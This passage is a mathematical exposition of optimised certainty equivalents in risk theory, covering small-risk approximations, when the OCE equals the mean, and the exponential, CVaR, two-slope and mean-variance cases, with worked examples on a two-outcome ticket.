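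For the ticket and the quadratic utility, substituting M = 50 − d turns the equation into d − 0.005d² = 12.5. The smaller solution is d = 13.40, so M is 36.60. The table compares the bounds for the ticket alone, the ticket bought at a price of 50, and the ticket with an extra 100.

| Payoff | Worst outcome | E[u(X)] | M | OCE | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 100 | 0 | 25 | 36.60 | 37.5 | 50 |
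| −50 or 50 | −50 | −12.5 | −13.40 | −12.5 | 0 |
| 100 or 200 | 100 | 50 | 136.60 | 137.5 | 150 |

M is never below the worst outcome, and like the OCE it rises by exactly the amount of cash added. Expected utility has neither property, so it is a poor bound for the third payoff, where it falls below the worst outcome. For the second payoff it equals the OCE, because the best offset there is 0. Neither M nor E[u(X)] is always the better bound.

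The classical certainty equivalent can be below or above the OCE. For the ticket alone it is 29.29, which is below the OCE, but for the ticket bought for 50 it is −11.80, which is above the OCE of −12.5. In both cases, the certainty equivalent and the OCE are below the mean.

### Small risks and smooth utilities

If u is smooth at 0, with slope 1 and second derivative u″(0), then for small t

u(t) ≈ t + ½u″(0)t², and so g(t) ≈ −½u″(0)t².

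The second derivative of a concave function is never positive, so the penalty is not negative. To this accuracy it is a squared distance, the best centre is the mean, and

E[X] − OCE_u(X) ≈ −½u″(0) · Var(X).

For the quadratic utility, −u″(0) is 0.01 and the estimate gives the exact gap of 12.5. For exponential utility, −u″(0) is β. With β = 0.02, the estimated gap for the ticket is 0.01 · 2,500 = 25, which gives an OCE of 25, while the exact value is 28.31. The approximation is poor because the ticket is too large a risk for this utility. Its outcomes lie 50 from the mean, which equals 1/β, and at about that distance the exponential curve differs noticeably from a parabola.

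Bäuerle and Rieder note that the classical certainty equivalent is also approximately a weighted combination of mean and variance. Its weight depends on how strongly u bends, relative to its slope, near the mean of X, whereas the OCE always uses the bend at 0. Under the quadratic utility, this approximation gives the ticket a risk premium of 25, twice the OCE's gap, because the slope of u has fallen to ½ at 50. Adding cash to the payoff changes this premium but not the OCE's gap.

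### Small risks and kinks

A kink at 0 in the utility function changes how the gap shrinks as payoffs get smaller. If k(t) = 2t for negative t and k(t) = t/2 otherwise, the penalty g(t) is |t| below the centre and t/2 above it. This penalty grows in proportion to the distance from the centre, not its square, so making a payoff ten times smaller makes the gap ten times smaller. Under exponential utility, the gap becomes about a hundred times smaller. The table shows the gaps for tickets with an even chance of paying 0 or a prize, with β = 0.02.

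| Prize | Mean | Estimated gap, exponential | Exact gap, exponential | Exact gap, k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.2496 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 25 | 21.69 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 2,500 | 465.34 | 250 |

Under k, the gap between the mean and the OCE is half the mean, whatever the size of the prize. With exponential utility, the gap is 0.5 per cent of the mean for a prize of 1 and 93 per cent for a prize of 1,000. The estimated gap of 2,500 for the largest prize is useless, because it would put the OCE at −2,000 for a ticket that cannot lose money.

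Economists call the two patterns second-order and first-order risk aversion. A person with a smooth utility is almost risk-neutral about small stakes, which is the source of Rabin's difficulty with small bets. A kink avoids this difficulty. For an even bet to lose L or win W, the OCE under k is −L + (L + W)/4, so a person with utility k accepts only if W is at least three times L. They turn down an even bet to lose 100 or win 105 at every level of wealth, because adding wealth raises the OCE with and without the bet by the same amount. But they accept an even bet to lose 2,000 or win 6,000.

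The gap shrinks in proportion to the payoff only if the slope of u is above 1 just to the left of 0 and below 1 just to the right. If the slope is exactly 1 for some distance to the right of 0, g is 0 there, so a small enough payoff has no gap when the centre is its worst outcome.

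## When it equals the expected value: linear utility and the other cases

The gap between the mean and the OCE is the smallest average of the penalty g(t) = t − u(t) that any offset can achieve. The simplest way to make it zero is to have no penalty at all. If u(t) = t for every t, the total for an offset η is

η + E[X − η] = η + E[X] − η = E[X].

With linear utility, the offset cancels, so the OCE is the mean. For the ticket that pays 0 or 100 with equal probability, an offset of 0 gives 0 + 50, an offset of 25 gives 25 + 25, and an offset of 1,000 gives 1,000 − 950. Every offset gives 50, so optimising over the offset has no effect.

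Under linear utility, moving money between the sure part and the risky part does not change the total value. A person who spends 25 before the draw has 25 less afterwards, and counts that as a loss of 25 whether the ticket wins or not. Under a strictly concave utility, losing the same 25 would reduce utility more after a losing draw than after a winning one, so some offsets are better than others.

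This person is risk-neutral, and so is also indifferent to insurance. Suppose the ticket's holder can choose one of two free contracts. The first pays 100 if the ticket pays nothing, and nothing if the ticket pays 100, leaving the holder with a sure 100. The second pays 0 or 100 on a separate coin toss. The two contracts have the same distribution, but only the first removes the risk. With u(t) = t, the ticket plus either contract is worth 100. With exponential utility and β = 0.02, the ticket is worth 100 with the first contract and 56.62 with the second. Liebrich (2026), in *A unifying perspective on the collapse to the mean for law-invariant functionals*, discusses a 2025 result by Maccheroni and colleagues that a person is risk-neutral exactly when they are indifferent in this way for every random wealth.

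### Why the slope must be 1

In this context "linear" has to mean slope 1. The lines 2t and t/2 gave an infinite OCE earlier, and every other slope apart from 1 does the same. If u(t) = st, the total is

s · E[X] + (1 − s)η.

Unless s is 1, this grows without limit as η moves in one direction, even if s is very close to 1. With s = 1.01, an offset of −10,000 gives the ticket a total of 50.5 + 100 = 150.5, and a more negative offset gives a larger total. A strictly concave utility would eventually stop this growth because each further unit of money later would be worth less, whereas under a linear utility each unit is worth the same.

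A line with slope 1 can also miss the origin. If u(t) = t + d, the total is E[X] + d for every offset. With d = 10, the ticket has an OCE of 60, and a payoff that is always 0 has an OCE of 10. The normalisation rules out both kinds of line, so the only line left is u(t) = t.

Under expected utility, every increasing linear utility describes a risk-neutral person, whatever its slope, because ranking payoffs by s · E[X] + d is the same as ranking them by E[X] when s is positive. The classical certainty equivalent is E[X] for all these utilities, since it does not depend on the scale of u. Wu and Xu's modified optimised certainty equivalent applies u to the offset as well. For u(t) = st it gives s · E[X], which is finite for every s but is the mean only when s is 1.

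### The condition for a single payoff

The OCE can equal the mean even when u is not linear. Let X be a bounded payoff whose values range from a to b (strictly, from its essential infimum to its essential supremum). Let u be a normalised concave utility, and call the set of amounts t with u(t) = t the identity interval.

The points where the graph of u meets the diagonal form an interval. Between any two such points, u lies on or above the diagonal because it is concave, and never above it because it is normalised, so the graph meets the diagonal everywhere between them. The interval contains 0 because u(0) = 0, and it contains its endpoints because u is closed.

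The condition is then

OCE_u(X) = E[X] exactly when the identity interval is at least b − a long.

This length is enough because the remainder X − η ranges from a − η to b − η, and changing the offset η shifts this range without changing its width. If the identity interval is at least that wide, some offset places the whole range inside it. The penalty is then zero for every value of X, so the gap is zero.

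For the converse, we only need to consider offsets from a to b, because no offset outside the payoff's range does better than the best one inside it.

Within that range, some offset η* achieves the smallest average penalty. We can choose a sequence of offsets whose average penalties approach the infimum, and some subsequence converges to a number η* between a and b. Since u is closed and g is never negative, Fatou's lemma, a standard result on limits of averages, shows that the average penalty at η* is at most the infimum.

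Now suppose the gap is zero. Then E[g(X − η*)] = 0. Since g is never negative, g(X − η*) is zero with probability 1, so the remainder X − η* lies in the identity interval with probability 1. The interval therefore contains both a − η* and b − η*, which are b − a apart.

If u(t) is below t for every t other than 0, the identity interval is the single point 0, so only constants satisfy the condition and every random payoff has an OCE strictly below its mean. Mortensen and Talebi call such utilities strongly risk-averse. Examples are exponential utility, the quadratic utility used earlier, and the kinked function k, with slope 2 for losses and ½ for gains. Any utility with a negative second derivative at 0 is also strongly risk-averse, because it immediately falls below t on both sides of 0 and, being concave, cannot return to t farther from 0.

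Concavity matters for the condition. Let u(t) be t rounded down to a multiple of 100. Then u(0) = 0 and u(t) ≤ t, but u(t) = t only at multiples of 100. The ticket still has an OCE of 50, because with η = 0 both remainders, 0 and 100, are multiples of 100. But a ticket that pays 0 or 50 has an OCE of 0, although its range is narrower. If u is concave and the OCE equals the mean for one payoff, it also does so for every payoff with the same or a smaller range.

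### A utility with a straight middle

For c ≥ 0, let u(t) be 2t + c for t < −c, t for −c ≤ t ≤ c, and c for t > c. Its slopes on these three pieces are 2, 1 and 0. The identity interval, from −c to c, has length 2c. The ticket's payoff has a range of 100, so its OCE should equal 50 once c is at least 50.

The penalty is zero between −c and c, and beyond that it is the distance to the nearer end:

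g(t) = max(|t| − c, 0).

The gap is therefore the average distance by which X misses a window of width 2c, for the best position of the window. If c is below 50, the window is too narrow to cover both 0 and 100. For any offset from c to 100 − c, the penalty is η − c when the ticket pays 0 and 100 − η − c when it pays 100. These average 50 − c whatever the offset, and offsets outside that stretch do worse. So the gap is 50 − c and the OCE is c. If c is 50 or more, the window covers both outcomes and the OCE is 50. Together,

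OCE_u(X) = min(c, 50).

| c | Length of identity interval | Best offsets | Gap | OCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 to 90 | 40 | 10 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 to 75 | 25 | 25 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 60 | 120 | 40 to 60 | 0 | 50 |

The location of the identity interval does not matter. The ticket also has an OCE of 50 under a utility with slope 1 from 0 to 100 (offset 0) or from −30 to 70 (offset 30).

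The OCE can equal the mean for one payoff and fall below it for a larger one. For a ticket with an even chance of paying 0 or a prize P, the same calculation gives an OCE of min(c, P/2). With c = 50, the OCE is 50 for a prize of 100, and it stays at 50 for prizes of 200 and 1,000, although the mean rises to 100 and 500. The equality can also fail for sums. Two independent tickets with a prize of 100 have an OCE of 50 each, but together they pay 0, 100 or 200, and no window of width 100 covers all three. The best window leaves an average penalty of 25, so the pair has an OCE of 75 and a mean of 100.

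The probabilities of the outcomes affect how far the OCE falls below the mean, but not whether the two are equal. Suppose a ticket pays 0 or 100 with probability 0.4995 each and 1,000 with probability 0.001. Its range is 1,000, so with c = 50 the OCE must be less than the mean. The best offset is still 50, and only the 1,000 prize is penalised, by 900. The mean is 50.95 and the OCE is 50.05, a gap of 0.9.

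These features make a utility with a long straight middle easy to misjudge. In Mortensen and Talebi's setting, a learning agent collects a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, so its total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. With c = 50, an agent that evaluates its future rewards with this OCE behaves exactly like a risk-neutral one, even though u doubles large losses and ignores large gains.

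A more extreme version keeps u(t) = t between −50 and 50 and sets it to −∞ everywhere else. The ticket's OCE is still 50. If the prize rises to 101, no offset keeps both outcomes inside the interval, and the OCE is −∞. This u drops to −∞ above t = 50, so it is not a utility in the usual sense, which must be nondecreasing. Blier-Wong and colleagues allow functions that decrease, but they exclude this one by requiring the loss function to be finite on an unbounded interval, which makes the OCE of every bounded payoff finite.

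### Where the classical certainty equivalent differs

The classical certainty equivalent equals the expected value under a different condition. If u is concave and strictly increasing, CE(X) = E[X] exactly when Jensen's inequality holds with equality, which happens only if u is a straight line over the payoff's values, from a to b. The line can have any positive slope. For the OCE, the slope must be 1, but the straight part can lie anywhere.

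| Utility | Payoff | Mean | Classical certainty equivalent | OCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 0 or 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| k | −50 or 50 | 0 | −18.75 | −25 |
| Straight middle, c = 50 | 0 or 100 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Straight middle, c = 50 | −50 or 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The function k is straight for gains, with slope ½, so the ticket's classical certainty equivalent under k is 50. Its OCE is 25, because the slope of ½ halves the value of money left for later. For the utility with the straight middle, the OCE is the larger of the two. The classical calculation counts a win of 100 as only 50, whereas the OCE first takes out 50, and the utility of each remainder is then equal to its amount.

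### Utilities that give the mean for every bounded payoff

For which utilities does the OCE equal the mean for all bounded payoffs at once? It must do so for tickets with every prize P, however large, so the identity interval must be longer than every P. An interval of infinite length that contains 0 includes either all positive numbers or all negative ones. Conversely, an infinitely long interval has room for every bounded payoff. For a normalised concave utility, then,

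OCE_u(X) = E[X] for every bounded X exactly when u(t) = t either for all t ≥ 0 or for all t ≤ 0.

Linear utility satisfies both alternatives, but either is enough, so the OCE can equal the expected value even when the utility looks far from risk-neutral. Suppose u(t) = t for gains and u(t) = 1000t for losses. The ticket's OCE is still 50. With an offset of 0, the remainder is 0 or 100, so there is no loss to multiply, and the total is ½ · 0 + ½ · 100 = 50. Every offset below 0 also gives 50. An offset of 50 gives 50 − 25,000 + 25 = −24,925.

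The person who paid 50 for the ticket can lose money, but this does not lower the OCE below the mean. Their payoff is −50 or 50, with a classical certainty equivalent of −24.975. In the OCE they choose η = −50, which means setting aside 50 now. Afterwards they have 0 or 100, and the total is −50 + 50 = 0, the mean. Setting aside the 50 does not reduce the total, because u values every later gain at exactly its amount. The person can therefore cover the worst outcome in full and avoid the penalty, even if the multiplier were a million or u were −∞ for every loss.

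This depends on being able to choose the offset η freely. If the person cannot set money aside, so that η must be at least 0, the best choice is η = 0, and the value of the position drops from 0 to −24,975.

The same thing happens when the penalty for losses is smooth. Let u(t) = t for gains and u(t) = t − 0.005t² for losses. This is the earlier quadratic utility, made linear for gains. The ticket's OCE is 37.5 under the quadratic utility and 50, its expected value, under this one. Someone who wants to penalise losses but leave gains alone might well choose such a function and get the expected value. The OCE falls below the mean for every random payoff only if u counts later losses at more than face value and later gains at less.

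In the mirror-image case, u(t) = t for losses and 0 for gains, so the person gets nothing from money left over. They can avoid having any left by setting η = 100, which means spending the whole prize in advance and owing 100 if the ticket loses. The expected debt is 50, so the total is 100 − 50 = 50. A larger η gives the same total, because every extra unit spent is owed later and debts count at face value.

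When a utility has one slope for gains and another for losses, the OCE equals the mean for every bounded payoff if either slope is 1. If the slope for gains is below 1 and the slope for losses is above 1, the OCE is below the mean for every payoff that has any randomness. The OCE does not jump between these cases, so a small change in slope can end exact equality but still leave the OCE close to the mean. For example, with a slope of 0.99 for gains and 1,000 for losses, the ticket's best offset is 0 and its OCE is 49.5. Lowering the slope for gains from 1 to 0.99 shortens the identity interval from a half-line to a single point, but it lowers the OCE by only 1 per cent.

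Mortensen and Talebi prove the result for the first half-line: if u(t) = t for all t ≥ 0, then OCE_u(X) = E[X]. Their proof takes the essential infimum of X as the offset, so the remainder is never negative and the total is E[X]. Since the OCE never exceeds the mean, it must equal E[X]. They need this result because their theorems on which OCEs an agent cannot learn from samples exclude exactly these utilities. The other half-line does not come up because those theorems concern utilities that are −∞ somewhere, and a nondecreasing u with u(t) = t for all losses lies between 0 and t for gains, so it is finite everywhere.

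Blier-Wong and colleagues cover both half-lines in a remark inside the proof of their uniqueness theorem. The theorem has to make an exception for the mean because the line u(t) = t, the function that multiplies losses by 1,000 and the function that sets gains to zero all produce the mean, and none is a shifted copy of another.

The proof begins by choosing numbers z₁ < 1 and z₂ > 1 at which the convex conjugate of the loss function is finite, with the remark that the risk measure would otherwise be the mean. In payoff terms, the conjugate at z is the supremum over t of u(t) − zt. (In the dual form of the OCE, z is a factor that reweights probabilities.) If u(t) = t for all gains, then for z < 1 the expression equals (1 − z)t on gains, which is unbounded above, so no z₁ exists. If instead u(t₀) < t₀ for some gain t₀, then z₁ = u(t₀)/t₀ works, because a concave u stays at or below the line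 z₁t from t₀ onwards. By the same argument for losses, no z₂ exists exactly when u(t) = t for all t ≤ 0. The remark therefore corresponds to two cases, one where u(t) = t for all gains and one where u(t) = t for all losses.

### One gamble at every scale

We can also test whether the OCE equals the mean without examining u. Suppose that the OCE of a single nonconstant payoff X, such as the ticket, is proportional to its size, so that OCE_u(rX) = r · w for some number w and every r, positive or negative. For the ticket, the mean of rX is 50r, and the OCE never exceeds the mean, so r · w ≤ 50r for every r. Positive r gives w ≤ 50 and negative r gives w ≥ 50, so w is 50. The OCE therefore equals the mean for tickets of every size, and so for every bounded payoff.

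Researchers call the general phenomenon the "collapse to the mean", and it first came up in insurance pricing. *Law-invariant functionals that collapse to the mean* (Bellini, Koch-Medina and colleagues, 2020) describes attempts to price insurance and financial contracts by one rule that depends only on the probability distribution of the payoff. In a market without trading costs, buyers and sellers face the same price per unit at any quantity. The paper shows that, under mild continuity conditions, a convex rule that depends only on the distribution must be the expected value, up to a constant and a factor, if it prices even one risky payoff with a nonzero mean in this way. An insurer could not stay in business with such a rule, because it leaves no margin above the average claim.

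If one payoff has a fixed price, a trader can add it to any portfolio, or remove it, at that price. Since the rule depends only on distributions, the same holds for every payoff with the same distribution, and combinations of these can reproduce almost any payoff. For example, take four equally likely states and tickets that pay 100 in two of them. A trader buys a ticket on states 1 and 2 and another on states 1 and 3, and sells one on states 2 and 3. The combination pays 200 in state 1 and nothing otherwise, and it costs 50 + 50 − 50 = 50, which is its mean.

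Liebrich gives a simpler argument that does not require convexity. It needs only one zero-mean gamble Z, not a constant, that a person can scale up indefinitely without raising the risk. Let X be any payoff with finitely many values. For a large enough r, the payoff E[X] + rZ is more variable than X, in the sense that every risk-averse person prefers X. As an illustration, every payoff between 0 and 100 with mean 50 is preferable to the ticket. For a risk measure ρ that respects such preferences, this gives

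ρ(E[X]) ≤ ρ(X) ≤ ρ(E[X] + rZ) ≤ ρ(E[X]),

so all four are equal, and X is exactly as risky as its mean. A continuity argument extends this to payoffs with infinitely many values. OCEs meet the conditions, since they add cash one for one and never reward extra variability when u is concave.

The OCE must equal the expected value only if the scaling is unlimited. Under the straight-middle utility with c = 50, an even bet to win or lose 1 can be scaled up to 50 without changing the OCE, but at a stake of 51 the OCE drops to −1, below the expected value of 0.

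The mean is also least suitable as a guide when stakes are large. Suppose someone has the utility with linear gains and a quadratic penalty for losses, and buys the ticket for 40, so the payoff is −40 or 60. If they multiply the stake by r, expected utility is 10r − 4r², which is negative once r exceeds 2.5. The OCE is 10r, so a stake of any size is acceptable under the OCE. *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* studies whether a criterion rejects every position that can lose money once the position is large enough. It finds that if the OCE passes this test, so does expected utility with the same u, but expected utility can pass when the OCE fails, as happens with the quadratic penalty.

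### Unbounded payoffs

If a payoff has no lowest or highest value but its mean is finite, the gap is still the infimum of the average penalty, though there may be no offset that achieves it.

If the identity interval is finite and the payoff is unbounded, the OCE is strictly below the mean. The penalty grows at least in proportion to the distance beyond either end of the interval, so very high and very low offsets lead to large expected penalties. A best offset therefore exists, and even with that offset some outcomes fall outside the interval. The gap between the mean and the OCE can be tiny. For a normally distributed payoff with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, the straight-middle utility with c = 50 gives a gap of about one millionth.

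If the identity interval is a half-line, whether the optimised certainty equivalent equals the expected value depends on the payoff's tails. When u(t) = t for all gains, the two are equal for a payoff with a lowest value, however large its highest values are. For example, an exponentially distributed payoff with mean 50 has no upper limit, but its lowest value is 0, so η = 0 gives exactly 50.

A normal payoff has no lowest value, so in the earlier example that counted losses twice, the total approached the mean of 50 without reaching it. The table shows how quickly the total approaches the mean for a standard deviation of 10, when u counts losses twice or 1,000 times.

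| Offset η | Average shortfall below η | Total, losses counted twice | Total, losses counted 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.989 | 46.01 | −3,935.43 |
| 40 | 0.833 | 49.17 | −782.32 |
| 30 | 0.0849 | 49.92 | −34.82 |
| 20 | 0.0038 | 49.996 | 46.18 |
| 0 | 0.0000005 | 49.9999995 | 49.9995 |

The OCE is 50 in both cases. A heavier penalty only requires a lower offset to come equally close.

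If u is −∞ for losses, the same payoff has an OCE of −∞, although its mean is 50. For any offset, the remainder is negative with positive probability, so its expected utility is −∞. Yet this utility gives the mean for every bounded payoff. Replacing all outcomes below −1,000 with −1,000 leaves the mean at 50 to any accuracy that matters, because those outcomes lie more than 100 standard deviations below the mean and will never occur in practice. But it changes the OCE from −∞ to the mean, because the offset −1,000 now leaves no losses.

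When u(t) = t for all gains, the OCE is either the mean or −∞. If some offset gives a finite average penalty, lowering the offset reduces the penalty for each outcome, eventually to zero. The average penalty therefore also tends to zero, and the OCE is the mean. If every offset gives an infinite average penalty, the OCE is −∞. With a quadratic penalty for losses, for instance, the OCE of a normal payoff is its mean, but the OCE is −∞ for a payoff with a finite mean whose losses are so heavy-tailed that their average square is infinite.

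If instead u is nondecreasing and u(t) = t for all losses, the penalty for a gain t is at most t. The average penalty is therefore finite whenever the mean is, and it tends to zero as the offset increases. The OCE then equals the mean for every payoff with a finite mean. However, no offset attains it if the payoff has no upper bound and u(t) is below t for large gains.

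## Exponential, tail-average and mean-variance cases

The best-known OCEs come from families of utility functions with one or two parameters that control how far the OCE falls below the mean. In each family the best offset η has a simple form.

### Exponential utility

The slope of u(t) = (1 − exp(−βt))/β is exp(−βt), so the condition for the best offset, E[u′(X − η)] = 1, becomes

E[exp(−β(X − η))] = 1.

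The offset is a fixed number, so exp(βη) comes out of the expectation, and exp(βη) · E[exp(−βX)] = 1. Taking logarithms gives

η = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)].

At this offset the expected utility of the remainder is (1 − 1)/β = 0, so the total is η. The best offset, the OCE, the classical certainty equivalent and Bühlmann's zero-utility price M are all the same number, which is 28.31 for the ticket when β = 0.02. The entropic risk measure is the negative of this number.

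Papers use different forms of the parameter. *Utility-Based Recovery Risk Measures* (Plückebaum and Weber, 2026) uses θ = 1/β, which is an amount of money (here 50) and so is easier to compare with the stakes. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) keeps β but makes it negative, which removes the minus signs from the formula.

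| β | 1/β | OCE of the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 48.75 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 37.99 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 28.31 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 13.73 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.93 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 |

As β goes to 0, the OCE tends to the mean, though for a random payoff it reaches the mean only in the limit. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on averages of exponentials, implies that the gap between the two is at most β(b − a)²/8 for a payoff with values between a and b. For the ticket, this bound is 1,250β. At β = 0.001 it is 1.25, which matches the true gap to two decimal places.

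As β grows, the OCE falls to the worst outcome. Suppose X is at most m with probability p. Then E[exp(−βX)] is at least p · exp(−βm), and so

OCE_u(X) ≤ m + (1/β) log(1/p).

The last term vanishes as β grows, and we can choose m as close to the worst outcome as we like. The probability p enters only through its logarithm, so for large β even a very unlikely bad outcome dominates. For example, a payoff that is 0 with probability one in a million and 100 otherwise has an OCE of 99.9997 when β = 0.02, but 13.8 when β = 1.

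Under exponential utility, the OCE of a sum of independent payoffs is the sum of their OCEs. If X and Y are independent, E[exp(−β(X + Y))] is the product of the separate expectations, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. With β = 0.02, a thousand independent tickets have an OCE of 28,311, although they pay more than 45,000 in total with a probability above 99.9 per cent. Holding many tickets makes the average payment per ticket predictable, but it does not raise the OCE per ticket. Anyone who applies exponential utility to a large pool therefore has to choose β for the size of the pool, not the size of one ticket.

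### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level τ is the average payoff over the worst fraction τ of cases. Its utility function is

u(t) = −(1/τ) max(−t, 0), with τ above 0 and at most 1.

A surplus adds nothing and each unit of shortfall costs 1/τ. The total for an offset η is

η − (1/τ) E[max(η − X, 0)].

Raising η slightly increases the sure part by the same amount. It also deepens the shortfall by that amount whenever X is at or below η, which lowers the expected utility by P(X ≤ η)/τ per unit of increase. Raising η therefore increases the total as long as P(X ≤ η) is below τ, so the best offset is the τ-quantile of X, where this probability reaches τ.

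If P(X ≤ η) is exactly τ at that point, the average shortfall is τη minus the contribution to E[X] of the cases at or below η. Dividing this shortfall by τ and subtracting the result from η cancels η and leaves the average of X over those worst cases.

The ticket has only two outcomes, so P(X ≤ η) jumps from 0 to 0.5 at η = 0 and from 0.5 to 1 at η = 100. For τ = 0.8 the best offset is 100, and the total is 100 − 50/0.8 = 37.5. Averaging the worst 80 per cent of cases directly gives the same value. These cases are the 50 per cent in which the ticket pays nothing and 30 of the 50 per cent in which it pays 100, so their average is 0.3 · 100/0.8 = 37.5.

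Splitting an outcome this way is easy to get wrong. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* lists CVaR as the mean of X given that X is at or below its quantile. For the ticket at τ = 0.8 the quantile is 100, so this gives 50 instead of 37.5. The conditional mean equals CVaR only when the probability of being at or below the quantile is exactly τ or when the quantile is the lowest possible payoff. Blier-Wong and colleagues define CVaR as the average of the quantiles at all levels in the tail, which also works for payoffs with jumps in their distribution. The ticket's quantile is 0 at levels up to 0.5 and 100 above that, so averaging over levels up to 0.8 again gives 37.5.

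| τ | Best offsets | CVaR of the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 100 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 16.67 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 37.5 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 47.37 |
| 1 | 100 or more | 50 |

At τ = 1 the worst cases are all the cases, and CVaR is the mean. The utility is then t for losses and 0 for gains, which gives the mean for every bounded payoff, as the previous section showed. To see how fast CVaR gets there, split the mean into its worst and best parts:

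E[X] = τ · CVaR_τ(X) + (1 − τ) · (average of the best fraction 1 − τ).

The gap is therefore (1 − τ) times the difference between the two averages. For the ticket at τ = 0.8, it is 0.2 · (100 − 37.5) = 12.5. CVaR tends to the worst outcome as τ goes to 0.

Pooling independent tickets raises the CVaR per ticket, whereas it makes no such difference under exponential utility. At τ = 0.5 a single ticket has a CVaR of 0, but a hundred independent tickets together have a CVaR of about 4,602, or 46 per ticket, because the worst half of the totals lies only a little below 5,000.

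### Why the free offset is useful

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, the manuscript of their 2000 article, showed that a single minimisation gives both the quantile and the tail average that defines CVaR, so the quantile need not be found first. They work with losses and with confidence levels of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, which correspond to τ = 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. "CVaR at 95 per cent" and "CVaR at 5 per cent" usually mean the same thing.

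Their theorem assumes that the loss distribution has no jumps. The best amounts to set aside then form a closed interval. Its left endpoint is the value at risk, the smallest amount that the loss stays at or below with at least the chosen probability. Switching from losses to payoffs reverses the sign, so the value at risk corresponds to the largest of the best offsets.

The gain is greatest when choosing a portfolio with the lowest CVaR. The quantile changes with the portfolio, and value at risk can have many local minima. Rockafellar and Uryasev instead minimise over the portfolio and the offset together. If the loss is convex in the portfolio, the joint problem is convex too, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. With a finite list of scenarios and returns that are linear in the portfolio, the problem becomes a linear programme, which standard software can solve even when it is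 very large.

They tested the method on a case with a known answer. If returns follow a normal distribution and the requirement on the expected return is binding, the portfolio with the lowest CVaR also has the lowest variance. They took three investments (the S&P 500 index, long-term US government bonds and shares in small companies), required an expected return of 1.1 per cent a month, and found the minimum-variance portfolio by a standard method. This was the benchmark for the portfolios they obtained by minimising CVaR over random samples.

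### Two slopes

CVaR ignores everything above its quantile. At τ = 0.5 the ticket has a CVaR of 0 whether the prize is 100 or a million. A utility function that also gives some value to gains avoids this:

u(t) = γ₁t for gains and γ₂t for losses, with 0 ≤ γ₁ < 1 < γ₂.

Wang and colleagues show that the resulting OCE is a weighted average of the mean and a CVaR. For any amount t we can write u(t) = γ₁t − (γ₂ − γ₁) max(−t, 0). Both gains and losses then count at γ₁, and losses carry an extra charge. Substituting this into the total for an offset η gives

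γ₁E[X] + (1 − γ₁)η − (γ₂ − γ₁) E[max(η − X, 0)].

The first term does not depend on η. If we take the factor 1 − γ₁ out of the other two, what remains is the total for CVaR, with 1/τ replaced by (γ₂ − γ₁)/(1 − γ₁). Hence

OCE_u(X) = γ₁E[X] + (1 − γ₁) CVaR_τ(X), where τ = (1 − γ₁)/(γ₂ − γ₁),

and the best offset is again the τ-quantile.

The kinked function k from earlier sections has slopes 1/2 and 2, so its level is τ = 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. The ticket pays nothing throughout its worst third of outcomes, so its CVaR at that level is 0 and its OCE is ½ · 50 + ½ · 0 = 25, as found before. CVaR is the case γ₁ = 0 and γ₂ = 1/τ.

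A mixture with weight λ on the mean and 1 − λ on CVaR at level τ corresponds to slopes γ₁ = λ and γ₂ = λ + (1 − λ)/τ. For example, equal weights on the mean and the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes require slopes of 0.5 and 10.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a mixture may be more useful in practice than CVaR alone, since it reflects both the average and the tail.

The ticket's OCE is the larger of two totals, each of which depends on only one slope. With an offset of 0, the remainder is never a loss and the total is 50γ₁. With an offset of 100, the remainder is never a gain and the total is 100 − 50γ₂. If γ₁ = 0.5 and γ₂ = 1.2, the totals are 25 and 40, so the OCE is 40, with an offset of 100.

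The OCE approaches the mean if either slope approaches 1. As γ₂ approaches 1, τ tends to 1 and CVaR tends to the mean, while as γ₁ approaches 1, the weight on CVaR tends to 0. The gap between the mean and the OCE is 1 − γ₁ times the difference between the mean and CVaR. That difference is at most the distance from the mean to the worst outcome, however large γ₂ is, which is why the ticket's OCE was as high as 49.5 with slopes of 0.99 and 1,000.

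### Quadratic utility and the variance

The quadratic function u(t) = t − κt², with κ > 0, gives the mean-variance criterion, which goes back to Harry Markowitz's work on choosing portfolios in 1952. The earlier calculation for κ = 0.005 works for every κ. The average penalty κE[(X − η)²] is smallest when η is the mean, where it equals κVar(X), so

OCE_u(X) = E[X] − κVar(X).

For the ticket this is 50 − 2,500κ, or 37.5 when κ = 0.005. It tends to 50 as κ goes to 0. As κ grows, it eventually falls below the worst outcome. It is 0 at κ = 0.02 and −25 at κ = 0.03, although the ticket cannot lose money.

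This happens because t − κt² falls after its peak at t = 1/(2κ), so the criterion can rank less money above more. For example, a second ticket that pays 10 or 410 on the same coin toss pays more than the first whichever way the coin lands. But its mean is 210 and its variance is 40,000, so its value is 210 − 200 = 10, below the first ticket's 37.5.

This failure of monotonicity is a serious defect in a criterion for choosing between payoffs. *Optimization of Risk Measures* objects more generally that mean-variance conflicts with stochastic dominance, which ranks one payoff above another when every risk-averse person would, and that the mean and the variance have different units. If payoffs are in pounds, the variance is in squared pounds, and κ has to convert one into the other. A κ of 0.005 for amounts in pounds becomes 0.00005 for the same amounts in pence.

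### Holding the utility constant past its peak

A simple repair is to stop the function from falling:

u(t) = t − κt² for t up to 1/(2κ), and u(t) = 1/(4κ) for larger t.

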